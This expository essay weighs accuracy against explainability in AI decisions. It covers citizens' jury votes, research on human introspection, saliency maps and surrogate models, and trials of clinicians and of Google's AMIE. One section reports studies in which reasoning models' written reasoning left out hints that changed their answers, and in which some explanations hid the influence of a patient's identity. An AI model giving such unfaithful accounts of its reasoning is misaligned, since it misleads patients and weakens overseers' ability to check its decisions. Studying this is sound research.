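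They then chose among the same three systems for each of four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution.

- **System A** was 75% accurate, which was below the level of a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to end.
- **System B** was 85% accurate, about as good as an expert. People could know which facts mattered but not how.
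- **System C** was 95% accurate, better than an expert, and gave almost no explanation.

The votes come from van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*.

| | Stroke | Kidney matching | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| System B | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| System C | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |
| Share for C | 86% | 92% | 25% | 22% |

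In the stroke case, jurors thought a quick and correct diagnosis saves lives and an explanation could come later. Several doubted that stroke patients ask how a doctor reached the diagnosis. In the kidney case, one juror compared the patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know that she has won but not the order the balls came out in. Jurors also wanted to avoid wasting a donated kidney on a patient whose body would reject it.

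They put less weight on accuracy in recruitment because they doubted that there was one best person for a job. An explanation could help a rejected applicant improve her chances next time, and it could also expose bias. In the criminal justice case, they thought an offender who was told which facts counted against him would know what to work on. Some doubted that software could judge something as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend. Others liked the most accurate system because they thought it would remove individual police officers' prejudices.

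The stakes alone can't explain this pattern. A 2022 study by Nussberger and others, cited by Hunsicker and colleagues, found that people put accuracy before interpretability when the stakes are high. But a wrong decision about prosecution is also serious, and most jurors gave up some accuracy for an explanation in that case. The ICO suggests other influences, including how urgent the decision is, whether the person can change the facts behind it, how much room it leaves for bias, and whether the data come from science or from social judgements. These suggestions fit what participants said in the four-country workshops.

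On the last day, most jurors said that the importance of explanations depends on the situation, and none thought that every AI decision needs one. Only one wanted AI to explain decisions that humans don't. Most wanted AI to give an explanation similar to a human's where a human would normally give one, but they were prepared to make exceptions for large gains in accuracy.

### What the votes leave open

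The organisers invented the accuracy figures to give jurors clear choices. A juror who chose System C over System B valued a partial explanation at less than ten percentage points of accuracy, but might have chosen differently if the gap had been one point, which is closer to the differences Rudin found in New York. The 15 jurors who chose System A in the criminal justice case were willing to give up 20 points for a full explanation, so they would surely give up one.

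Jurors also couldn't vote for a human expert who was right 85% of the time and could answer questions, because all three options were automated systems. At recruitment, 23 of the 36 jurors had said they weren't comfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems become more accurate, about the same proportion as in a national survey. Their later votes for System C don't show that they had changed their minds, because they couldn't choose to keep a human in charge. In the kidney case, jurors also considered it part of a doctor's job to tell patients the decision and answer their questions. Many of them may have pictured a doctor passing on the result, which is less than full replacement.

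Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that the witnesses differed between cases. In the medical ones, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supports people after a stroke. In the others, they heard from people who would use the software, such as recruitment staff, but not from anyone it might reject. The ICO adds that the organisers may have overemphasised accuracy, said nothing about how robust the systems were, and encouraged jurors to think about the majority who get a correct decision. Some people at its industry discussions doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving the wrong diagnosis.

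In the kidney case, a patient who receives a kidney, like a lottery winner, needs no explanation, but most patients are not chosen. A patient who has waited two years and sees kidneys go to others has a strong reason to ask why, especially if her record contains an error. One juror raised a related worry, that the data would favour people who were already fairly well.

The two juries heard the same evidence, yet in the recruitment case the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose System B. People who deliberate together influence each other, so the 36 votes aren't independent. The jurors had also applied to take part, mostly through a job website, and received £500. The organisers matched them to the English population by age, education and other characteristics, which makes them more representative, but two groups of 18 are too small to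 give precise percentages.

McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, reanalysed the juries and thinks the official report made their preferences look too clear. She interprets the results in terms of ambivalence, adds other measures, and points out that explanations can take different forms. The published answers give this reading some support. In the kidney case, 13 jurors said it was very or fairly important for a person to receive an explanation, but only three voted for a system that gave one, so at least ten wanted an explanation but chose the system without it. Their votes show what they would give up, but not that they regarded it as a loss. These jurors would probably be more satisfied if the hospital could offer System C with, say, information about how often it is wrong and how to correct a record.

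### Surveys with more people

Hunsicker and colleagues put similar choices to 468 people online, most of them in Britain. Each participant acted as the person choosing a system for an organisation in one of four fields: predicting an eye disease, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. The systems again had 75%, 85% or 95% accuracy and full, partial or no transparency.

People again cared more about accuracy in medicine. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were about 1.9 times as high there as in hiring or credit scoring, and 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. But the preference was much weaker than in the juries. The researchers' statistical model implies that roughly four in ten participants chose the most accurate system in medicine, and three in ten in hiring. The field, the wording and the participant's accountability together explained only about 4% of the variation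 in choices.

Several differences could explain the gap between four in ten and the jurors' 86% or 92%. The online participants spent about seven minutes on the task, heard no witnesses, and took the organisation's point of view. Their medical case was also less urgent, because it concerned the risk of developing macular degeneration, an eye disease, rather than an emergency. These two studies can't establish which difference mattered most, so it would be a mistake to quote the jury figures as the share of the public that would accept unexplained medical decisions.

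The survey partly tests the ICO's worry about how organisers present the choice. Half the participants read that a system was right in, for example, 95% of cases, and half that it was wrong in 5%. Mentioning errors made people trust their chosen system slightly less, but it had no clear effect on which system they chose. This is some evidence that the wording used in the juries didn't sway their choices. But imagining being one of the 5% is a bigger change than rewording a percentage, and the survey doesn't show how that would affect people's choices.

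In an exploratory analysis, preferences also varied with personality. People inclined to trust automated systems leaned towards accuracy, while people who enjoy exploring how technology works leaned towards transparency. If the pattern holds up, an organisation may get more transparency than its customers would have chosen when technical staff pick its software, and less when enthusiasts for automation do.

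Doctors may want explanations more than patients do. Van der Veer and colleagues mention a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI. But the physicians weren't asked to give up any accuracy for it, and patients would probably also want an explanation if it didn't reduce accuracy. Physicians have another reason to want one, since they may have to answer for a recommendation they followed.

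### What preferences can settle

A public health service has to choose a stroke system for everyone, and the views of people who may one day need it are evidence of what would serve them. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, note that AI ethics often relies on principles written by experts and excludes the people the systems affect. They examine citizens' juries as an alternative. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude from their own citizens' juries that requirements for explanation should differ between fields, because a rule that everyone is always entitled to one may go against people's preferences and interests.

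That is a good argument against imposing explanations on people who would rather have the accuracy, but a weaker one against letting individuals ask for an explanation. Five jurors wanted a partial explanation of stroke diagnoses even if it made the diagnoses ten points less accurate. If Vredenburgh is right that each person has their own claim to an explanation, the other 31 jurors can't give up that claim for them.

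The kidney vote conflicts most directly with expert opinion. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) includes the allocation of scarce resources among the decisions for which opacity is an especially serious problem, yet the jurors gave the opaque system its largest majority in the kidney case. Neither greater numbers nor better qualifications settle the disagreement. The experts have the better argument if the jurors were thinking mainly of patients who receive a kidney. Researchers could test whether they were by having a new jury hear from someone the system had passed over.

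Preferences also depend on what people are used to. Jurors saw little need to explain a stroke diagnosis partly because doctors don't usually explain one now. If hospitals had always given a short explanation, the same jurors might have seen its removal as a loss. A hospital therefore can't justify giving no explanation by pointing out that patients don't expect one.

A vote for explanation can also wrong people. In the criminal justice case, System A would make 250 wrong decisions per 1,000 offenders and System C would make 50. An offender who would rather have the smaller chance of a mistake, even an unexplained one, could reasonably object to being assigned System A because other people value reasons. Rudin's evidence suggests that a police force may not have to make this trade-off. Readable models have done about as well as opaque ones on this kind of data, which includes age and previous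 offences, so the force should look for an accurate model with readable rules before it asks anyone to choose between accuracy and explanation.

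## Whether AI explanations are as good as human ones

Most of the jurors wanted AI to explain a decision about as well as a person would. To apply that standard, a hospital has to know how good people's explanations are. The double-standard argument depends on the claim that people often misreport their own reasons, which psychologists have been testing for half a century.

### How well people know their own reasons

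In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described a survey in which 52 shoppers were asked to pick the best-quality pair from four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected their choice, almost all of them denied it.

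In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning a relevant pair raised the average chance of the answer it was meant to prompt from 10% to 20%. Students who answered "Tide" said that it was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all still remembered them.

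In a third experiment, which is closer to a job interview, students watched one of two recordings of a teacher with a European accent. He was friendly in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the cold version tended to find his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and believed these had made them like him less. In fact, his coldness had made his accent and appearance seem worse.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in general. They add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

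These experiments compare groups, so they can't prove that any particular shopper gave a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. The figure was no more than 26% even when the researchers counted everyone who later claimed to have noticed.

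Participants who hadn't noticed the swap explained choices they had never made, and some of them cited features that only the rejected face had. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices, so a listener couldn't have told a true account from an invented one by the speaker's confidence.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that sceptics have misread the stocking survey. It distinguishes a decision process from the psychological causes of that process, and claims that introspection reveals only the process. So a shopper might report correctly that she compared the knit of each pair, without knowing why the last pair seemed better. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a rejected job applicant much. A recruiter might report correctly that she compared two candidates' answers,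 without knowing that the applicant's accent made his seem worse. He still wouldn't learn what counted against him.

### When people report their reasons accurately

More recent research suggests that people are much better at reporting what drove their choices when they compare options on a list of known facts. In the 2025 study *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. Each option came with nine facts, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each fact, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the participants' choices.

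A correlation of 1 would mean that a participant's reported weights perfectly matched the pattern of her actual ones. The averages were 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and the average guess was 0.44.

Participants could have worked out their weights by looking back at their choices, as an outsider might. To test this, the researchers showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person for accuracy. These observers did worse, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the participants probably knew something about their own thinking that their choices didn't reveal.

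Participants were worse at reporting how they had combined the facts, for instance whether they had considered only the most important one. Between 35% and 47% identified their method correctly, compared with the 17% expected by chance. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and no personality scale or reasoning test predicted who would be accurate. The researchers had also told participants in advance to pay attention to how they were choosing, and few loan officers do this.

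A loan file resembles the list of facts about a home, so a loan officer may be able to say fairly accurately how much weight she gave to income and debt. But a radiologist reading a mammogram has no such list and may not be able to name what made a shadow look suspicious.

In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues asked British family doctors to rate imaginary patients for cholesterol-lowering drugs. They worked out how 13 facts affected those decisions and compared this with how the doctors said they prescribed. Harries's 1995 thesis on the same subject, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, found that doctors tended to overrate the importance of certain facts. Their accounts of their decisions matched the information they looked up more closely than the information they used. For example, a doctor might always check whether a patient smokes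 and sincerely list smoking among her reasons, even though it rarely changes what she prescribes.

In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 family doctors tried to pick out their own policy from a set that included their colleagues'. They were no better at recognising the policy they had stated than the one researchers had calculated from their decisions. Stating a policy evidently gave them no special familiarity with it. They may also have had some sense of how they really prescribed.

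### Why human decisions seem easier to understand

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, studied how well outsiders think they understand other people's decisions. In each of three experiments, about 400 people considered either a human expert or an algorithm doing the same job. Some rated their understanding from 1 to 7 straight away, while others first explained in detail how the expert or algorithm would decide.

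| Decision-maker | Rating given straight away | Rating given after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge assessing the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter assessing video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist reading MRI scans | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People who had tried to explain the radiologist's work rated their understanding of it 1.75 points lower than people who hadn't. For the algorithm, the difference was 0.56 points. Bonezzi and colleagues think this is partly because people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person makes it the same way. In a further experiment, some participants first described how they differed from a radiologist. When they then tried to explain the radiologist's work, their ratings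 fell by 0.36 points, compared with 1.06 points for participants who hadn't considered the differences.

In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found a similar illusion about medical decisions in experiments with 2,699 people. They argue that it makes people more reluctant to use medical AI. In *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, Young (2022) suggests a better reason to trust experts without an explanation. Judges, for example, have survived years of competition, which is some evidence that their methods work. An algorithm could earn trust similarly, through a good record.

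The illusion is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which people say they would miss a human explanation, since some of them may overestimate how much they understand now. But the ratings measure only how well people feel they understand, and the participants were members of the public. A radiologist would probably explain another radiologist's work much better than a member of the public would.

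### When a stated reason shapes later decisions

The philosopher Uwe Peters accepts that people often invent reasons, but denies that human and AI decisions are therefore equally opaque. He thinks the comparison leaves out what people do after giving a reason.

1. When a recruiter says she rejected someone for lack of experience, she commits herself to treating experience as important, as well as describing her decision.
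2. If she then hires someone with just as little experience, her colleagues will criticise her for being inconsistent.
3. She therefore tends to bring later decisions into line with her stated reason, which becomes a real influence even if she invented it the first time.
4. A program that explains an opaque model has no such effect on the model. If its explanation is wrong, it stays wrong until a person corrects it.

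Peters illustrates the last step with a model that predicts reoffending. The explanation program reports that a man's age raised his score, but the model used his ethnicity, which is correlated with age in the records. The model will go on using ethnicity, whereas a judge who gave the same false explanation might start to consider age.

Later choice-blindness experiments support the third step. When people saw the same faces again, they tended to choose the one they had justified, even though they had originally rejected it. In another study, researchers misled people about their answers to political questions, and many defended the opposite of their original answers. The change in their views was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for the new view.

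This evidence also exposes a weakness in the argument. People who were tricked into defending a preference they had never had then adopted it because they had defended it, so this kind of consistency can preserve a mistake. And if the recruiter rejected the applicant because of his accent but gave him an invented reason, he gains nothing when she treats the next applicant's experience more consistently.

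Peters also argues that stated reasons must be fairly reliable, because people rarely accuse each other of inconsistency. But colleagues can notice inconsistency only if they see enough comparable decisions. The pathologists who disagreed with their own earlier ratings would probably never have found out in the course of their ordinary work. His argument is stronger for judges who publish their reasons, since lawyers can compare those reasons with later rulings.

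Peters also argues that professional intuition can come from rules that a profession has discussed and tested, whereas an opaque model's behaviour comes largely from patterns in data. A doctor, for example, may use such rules to recognise an illness at once, even if she no longer remembers the reasons she learned as a student. Peters concedes that professional training can also pass on prejudice, and he claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than AI decisions.

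### How software explains an opaque model

The most familiar explanation of a medical image is a *saliency map*, or heat map. Suppose a neural network gives a chest X-ray a score of 90% for pneumonia. In a simple version, the software makes the map in three steps:

1. It calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker.
2. It gives the pixels with the largest effects the warmest colours.
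3. It lays the colours over the X-ray.

A doctor can then see that the lower left lung mattered, but not whether the network responded to fluid, the edge of the heart or a flaw in the image, because all three may lie under the same patch of colour.

For a risk score based on a patient's record, developers can use a *local surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates the opaque one for patients like her. A well-known method called LIME works roughly like this for a patient whom an opaque model gives a 40% risk of sepsis:

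1. The software makes many altered copies of her record, for example with normal blood pressure or slower breathing.
2. It runs the opaque model on every copy.
3. It fits a short weighted sum to the results, giving most importance to the copies closest to her real record.
4. It lists the facts with the largest weights.

The list may be accurate for small changes but wrong for larger ones, just as a straight line can follow a curve only for a short distance. It may also give weight to the wrong fact when two facts usually occur together, as in Peters's example of age and ethnicity.

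*Feature attribution* divides a score among the facts that produced it. One common method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a reward among people who earned it together. Suppose the model gives a typical patient a 10% risk. Low blood pressure alone raises this to 20%, rapid breathing alone raises it to 14%, and both together raise it to 40%. The software considers both orders in which it could add the facts and averages the increases:

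- blood pressure: ((20 − 10) + (40 − 14)) / 2 = 18 points
- breathing: ((14 − 10) + (40 − 20)) / 2 = 12 points

The two shares add up to 30 points, the whole difference between this patient's score and the typical patient's. A doctor could easily misread the 18-point share for blood pressure as the amount the score would fall if her blood pressure were normal. If her breathing were still rapid, the score would fall by 26 points, to 14%. The shares also depend on whom the developers treat as typical, so two honest developers could explain the same score differently.

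### Are approximate explanations worth having?

In a 2021 article in *Science*, the philosopher and lawyer Boris Babic and his co-authors warned doctors against relying on explainable AI. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* sets out their reasons. The first is that an invented rationale gives doctors "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they know how the model works. The second is that changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation. The third is that accountability is hard to establish when a medical system contains several opaque parts, because an investigator would have to piece together partial explanations to find out what went wrong.

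They make an exception for decisions such as allocating scarce dialysis machines, where they would use an interpretable model from the start and accept some loss of accuracy for the sake of a fair procedure.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) worry particularly about how doctors read heat maps. If the warm colours cover a part of the lung where a doctor can see signs of pneumonia, she will probably assume that the network used those signs. Ghassemi and colleagues doubt that current methods can reassure anyone about an individual patient's diagnosis. They would rely on thorough testing of the model and keep explanation methods mainly for developers looking for faults.

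Sometimes a saliency map hardly depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained networks' settings with random ones, so that the networks could no longer recognise anything. The maps from some popular methods barely changed. Other methods passed this test, so a hospital can at least use it to reject the methods that fail.

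An explanation may mislead people even if they never read it. In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found that believing they could look up an explanation made people feel they understood an algorithm, and could lead them to rely on it without good reason. An "explain" button in a hospital could have this effect even if nobody pressed it.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, replies that critics have gone too far. It accepts that the explanations are approximations but argues that they can still give doctors a working understanding of a system, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify decisions they make with AI.

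The third benefit doesn't require the approximation to be faithful. If a heat map draws a radiologist's attention to a shadow she had overlooked, she can examine it and cite it as her reason for ordering a biopsy. She can do this even if the network responded to something next to the shadow, because the shadow is on the image and other radiologists can check it. But this works only when a radiologist examines the marked area. If the software decides alone, a patient who receives the map can't tell whether that area contains a good reason for the diagnosis.

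### Reasons written by language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text may not show how they reached the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether the written reasoning of two AI models revealed what had influenced their answers. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

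The design closely resembles that of the word-pair experiment, in which students almost never mentioned the pairs that had influenced them. The tasks are too different to show whether people or models are more candid, but in both cases the explanations gave a sensible reason and left out a cause that the experimenters had introduced.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) rewrote medical questions to change or remove one fact about the patient, and measured how much this affected a model's answers. They then compared the measured effect with the effect implied by the model's explanations. Some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some concealed the influence of a person's identity. A patient who received a misleading explanation might dispute the wrong fact.

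Written reasoning is more informative when a model can't reach the answer without it, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR gave models hints so complicated that they had to work through them in writing, and the written reasoning then nearly always showed that the models had used them. A simple hint, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, is easy to leave out because a model can use it without any written work. By this reasoning, a written calculation of a drug dose is better evidence of how a model got its answer than a paragraph about why a rash looks harmless.

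Language models may also have some ability to report their own priorities. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) used a method similar to that of the study of homes and films. They trained two OpenAI models to choose between options such as flats according to randomly generated weights, without telling the models the weights. The models could then describe those weights with some accuracy, which improved with further training. As in the human study, the task involved a short list of named facts.

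Developers have since replaced all the models in these experiments, and newer ones may do better or worse. A hospital would therefore have to repeat the tests on the version it plans to use.

Written reasoning also complicates Peters's contrast between people and AI. A program like LIME can't affect the model it explains, but when a language model writes its reasoning first, it uses that text to help produce the answer. If it writes that a patient's kidneys are failing, it is more likely to choose a low dose. That influence normally ends with the conversation, so the reason won't affect how the model assesses the next patient unless someone stores it and supplies it again. The recruiter's colleagues, however, may remember what she told them.

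### Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

If explanations reveal faulty reasoning, clinicians who see them should be less likely to follow wrong advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

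Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model, and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps. For the biased models, these could mark parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease, which should have warned the clinicians.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
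|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost by following biased advice. Even that gain may be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Two-thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that AI models could be systematically biased, so training might help them read the maps more critically. Still, the experiment is a serious problem for the claim that clinicians can use such explanations as a safeguard, because most of the harm remained even though the maps gave them a real clue about what was wrong with the model.

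A different kind of explanation didn't solve the problem in a later experiment. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) showed 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, chest X-rays with AI advice. Some explanations marked the relevant area on the patient's X-ray, while others compared the X-ray with typical examples of the disease.

When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with marked areas and 85.3% with typical examples. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%. Marking the area made good advice more persuasive, but neither kind of explanation enabled most physicians to reject bad advice. Every physician received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better with none.

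Fluent text may carry a similar risk. In a trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT to 44 physicians who had all completed training in the use of AI. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. This group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against about 85% in the group with unaltered recommendations. The trial didn't compare recommendations with and without reasons, so its results don't separate the effect of a persuasive explanation from that of a wrong answer.

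These results fit the disappointing experiments that Buijsman reported. They also matter for full replacement, where no clinician checks the advice. If trained physicians miss most of the errors an explanation could reveal, patients reading it at home are unlikely to catch more.

### Matching people at causal explanation

When a decision depends on a short list of recorded facts, software can already explain it better than people can. The three-rule list for predicting arrests is a complete account of how its predictions are calculated. Even the most accurate participants in the study of homes and films came close to a complete account of their own judgements but didn't reach it. A lender or court that uses an interpretable model therefore has no reason to accept a less accurate account of its decisions.

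It is unsettled whether explanations of opaque AI models are as good as human ones. Peters knew of no study that directly compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions. People misreport what influenced them, heat maps and surrogate models misrepresent what influenced a network, and language models' explanations often omit a hint that changed the answer. These findings do not show that the errors are equally common or equally harmful.

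Software has one practical advantage over people, because its decisions can be rerun to test an explanation. If a lender's program gives an unpaid phone bill as the reason for refusing a loan, the lender can delete the bill from a copy of the file and run the program again. If the program still refuses the loan, the bill wasn't decisive, and the lender should look for another cause before it writes to the applicant. Nobody can make a loan officer forget the phone bill and decide again. An institution that owes people a causal explanation should therefore have to run such tests, and shouldn't send out an explanation merely because it resembles one a person would give.

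### Matching people at justification

A patient can use a justification without knowing what caused the software's output. If a report recommends a biopsy because a lump has grown by four millimetres since last year, another doctor can measure the lump in both images and check whether the guidelines advise a biopsy then. Language models can write this kind of report, and the experiments on hidden hints don't show that their justifications are worse than doctors' when the facts and the medical standards are correct.

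But a well-written justification can also support a wrong diagnosis, and the experiments with clinicians suggest that readers often won't notice. To match a good doctor, software would have to include the evidence against its conclusion and the main alternative diagnosis, since readers can't easily spot what a report leaves out. Evaluators could test this by giving specialists a set of reports from doctors and a set from software, both with some wrong diagnoses, and counting how many errors they catch in each set.

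Peters points out that when a doctor justifies a decision, her colleagues can also hold her to the reasons she gave. A hospital can create a substitute for this by recording the reasons its software gives and checking whether it makes the same recommendations for similar patients. If the software recommends a biopsy for one patient because her lump grew by four millimetres, but recommends sending home another whose lump grew just as much, someone at the hospital should have to find a relevant difference or review both cases.

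## Whether AI can match clinicians in dialogue

A written report can justify a diagnosis, but the patient may have questions it doesn't answer, or know something that would change it. Suppose a woman tells her doctor that she has had a dry cough for a month. Their conversation has several parts, which evaluators can test separately:

- **Taking a history.** The doctor asks about new medicines and learns that she started a blood-pressure tablet six weeks ago. Some of these tablets cause a dry cough.
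- **Answering questions.** She asks whether it could be cancer, and he explains why that is unlikely at her age in someone who has never smoked.
- **Conveying uncertainty.** He says the tablet is probably to blame, but that she should have an X-ray if she is still coughing a month after changing it.
- **Learning what she wants.** She sings in a choir, so a cough that another patient might put up with matters a lot to her.
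- **Changing the plan after an objection.** He suggests a different tablet. She says that it made her ankles swell years ago, and he chooses a third.

### Text consultations with actors

Google has tested most of these parts with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system that uses a language model to hold medical conversations. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians, using the format of an exam in which medical students interview actors who play patients. In each of 159 scenarios, an actor had one text chat with a doctor and one with AMIE, in random order and without being told which was which. According to an earlier version of the study, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), both the doctors and AMIE had instructions not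 to reveal whether they were human.

AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the clinicians'. The actors also rated it significantly higher on 25 of 26 qualities, and specialist physicians who read the conversations rated it higher on 30 of 32. The qualities on which it was rated higher included empathy and explaining the patient's condition.

AMIE had no significant lead on the other three. The actors rated one of these, acknowledging mistakes, in only 46 scenarios, because someone first had to make a mistake and have it pointed out. The specialists rated the other two, which were whether the advice about escalating the case was appropriate and whether the consultation was free of *confabulation*, meaning false statements or references to things nobody had said. Failures in these three respects could be the most dangerous, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that AMIE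 and the doctors were equally good at them.

To find out why AMIE's diagnoses were better, the researchers gave it transcripts of the doctors' consultations. It diagnosed about as accurately from these as from its own conversations, and more accurately than the doctors had. So AMIE was probably better than the doctors at interpreting information from patients, but no better at getting it.

The scenarios were easier for AMIE than ordinary practice would be. Only ten featured patients with no new worrying diagnosis, whereas primary care doctors spend much of their time ruling out disease. The actors may also have described their symptoms more clearly than real patients do. In a further test with simulated patients, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate when the patient had a poor command of English.

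### How typing handicaps doctors

Doctors are used to taking a history in person, by telephone or by video, and they write to patients mostly about things like test results and repeat prescriptions. In a text chat they can't hear that a patient is short of breath or hesitates before answering, or use their tone of voice to reassure her. The doctors in the AMIE study had two practice sessions with the chat system. AMIE also wrote much longer replies, which may have made it seem to have taken more time over each patient.

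A later test, *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), added images and documents but kept the chat format. In August 2026, Google published its first comparison in which everyone could talk. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten American primary care physicians and a new version of AMIE consulted with actors by video in 100 scenarios. Other physicians then scored the consultations.

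| | AMIE | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 91% | 77% |
| History-taking | 86% | 78% |
| Observation and physical examination | 74% | 47% |
| Communication | 85% | 68% |

The physicians still scored AMIE clearly higher than the doctors, while the actors were less impressed. They preferred AMIE for assessing and explaining their condition, but rated it and the doctors about equally for empathy and for addressing their concerns. They tended to favour the doctors for building rapport and partnership, though these differences could be due to chance.

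Actors no longer rated AMIE as more empathetic than the doctors, as one would expect if typing had held the doctors back. But the doctors, the scenarios and AMIE had also changed, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

Even by video the doctors weren't working normally. The researchers had asked them to turn their cameras off because AMIE has no face and they didn't want the actors to judge the doctors by their looks. Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that seeing a doctor's expression contributes to trust and rapport. To find out what patients would lose if AMIE replaced doctors, a hospital would have to compare it with doctors whom patients can see.

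The new version also had trouble with nonverbal signals. In automated tests it scored 29% on judging a patient's emotional state. It sometimes detected a problem but didn't act on it, and it couldn't interrupt an actor who was doing an exercise incorrectly. When a patient says "fine" in a flat voice after hearing the plan, a good doctor asks what is bothering her. If AMIE simply accepts the answer, it may miss her objection.

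### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports the first test of AMIE with real patients. At a Boston clinic, 100 patients chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every conversation, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, but never had to. One physician did correct AMIE after it told a patient that an operation she'd already had was still to come.

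The researchers checked the records of 98 patients eight weeks later. AMIE had included the final diagnosis in its list of possibilities in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Physicians who didn't know whose work they were judging found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's doctors in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their treatment plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value. The doctors had the advantage of examining the patients, and many had read AMIE's conversation beforehand.

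The trial is good evidence that AMIE can take a history from real patients, at least those who speak English, own a computer and agree to take part. Before giving its assessment, AMIE summarised what it had understood and invited corrections, a sensible way to catch errors. No group of patients chatted with a doctor instead, so the trial can't show whether patients would have found AMIE or a doctor easier to talk to.

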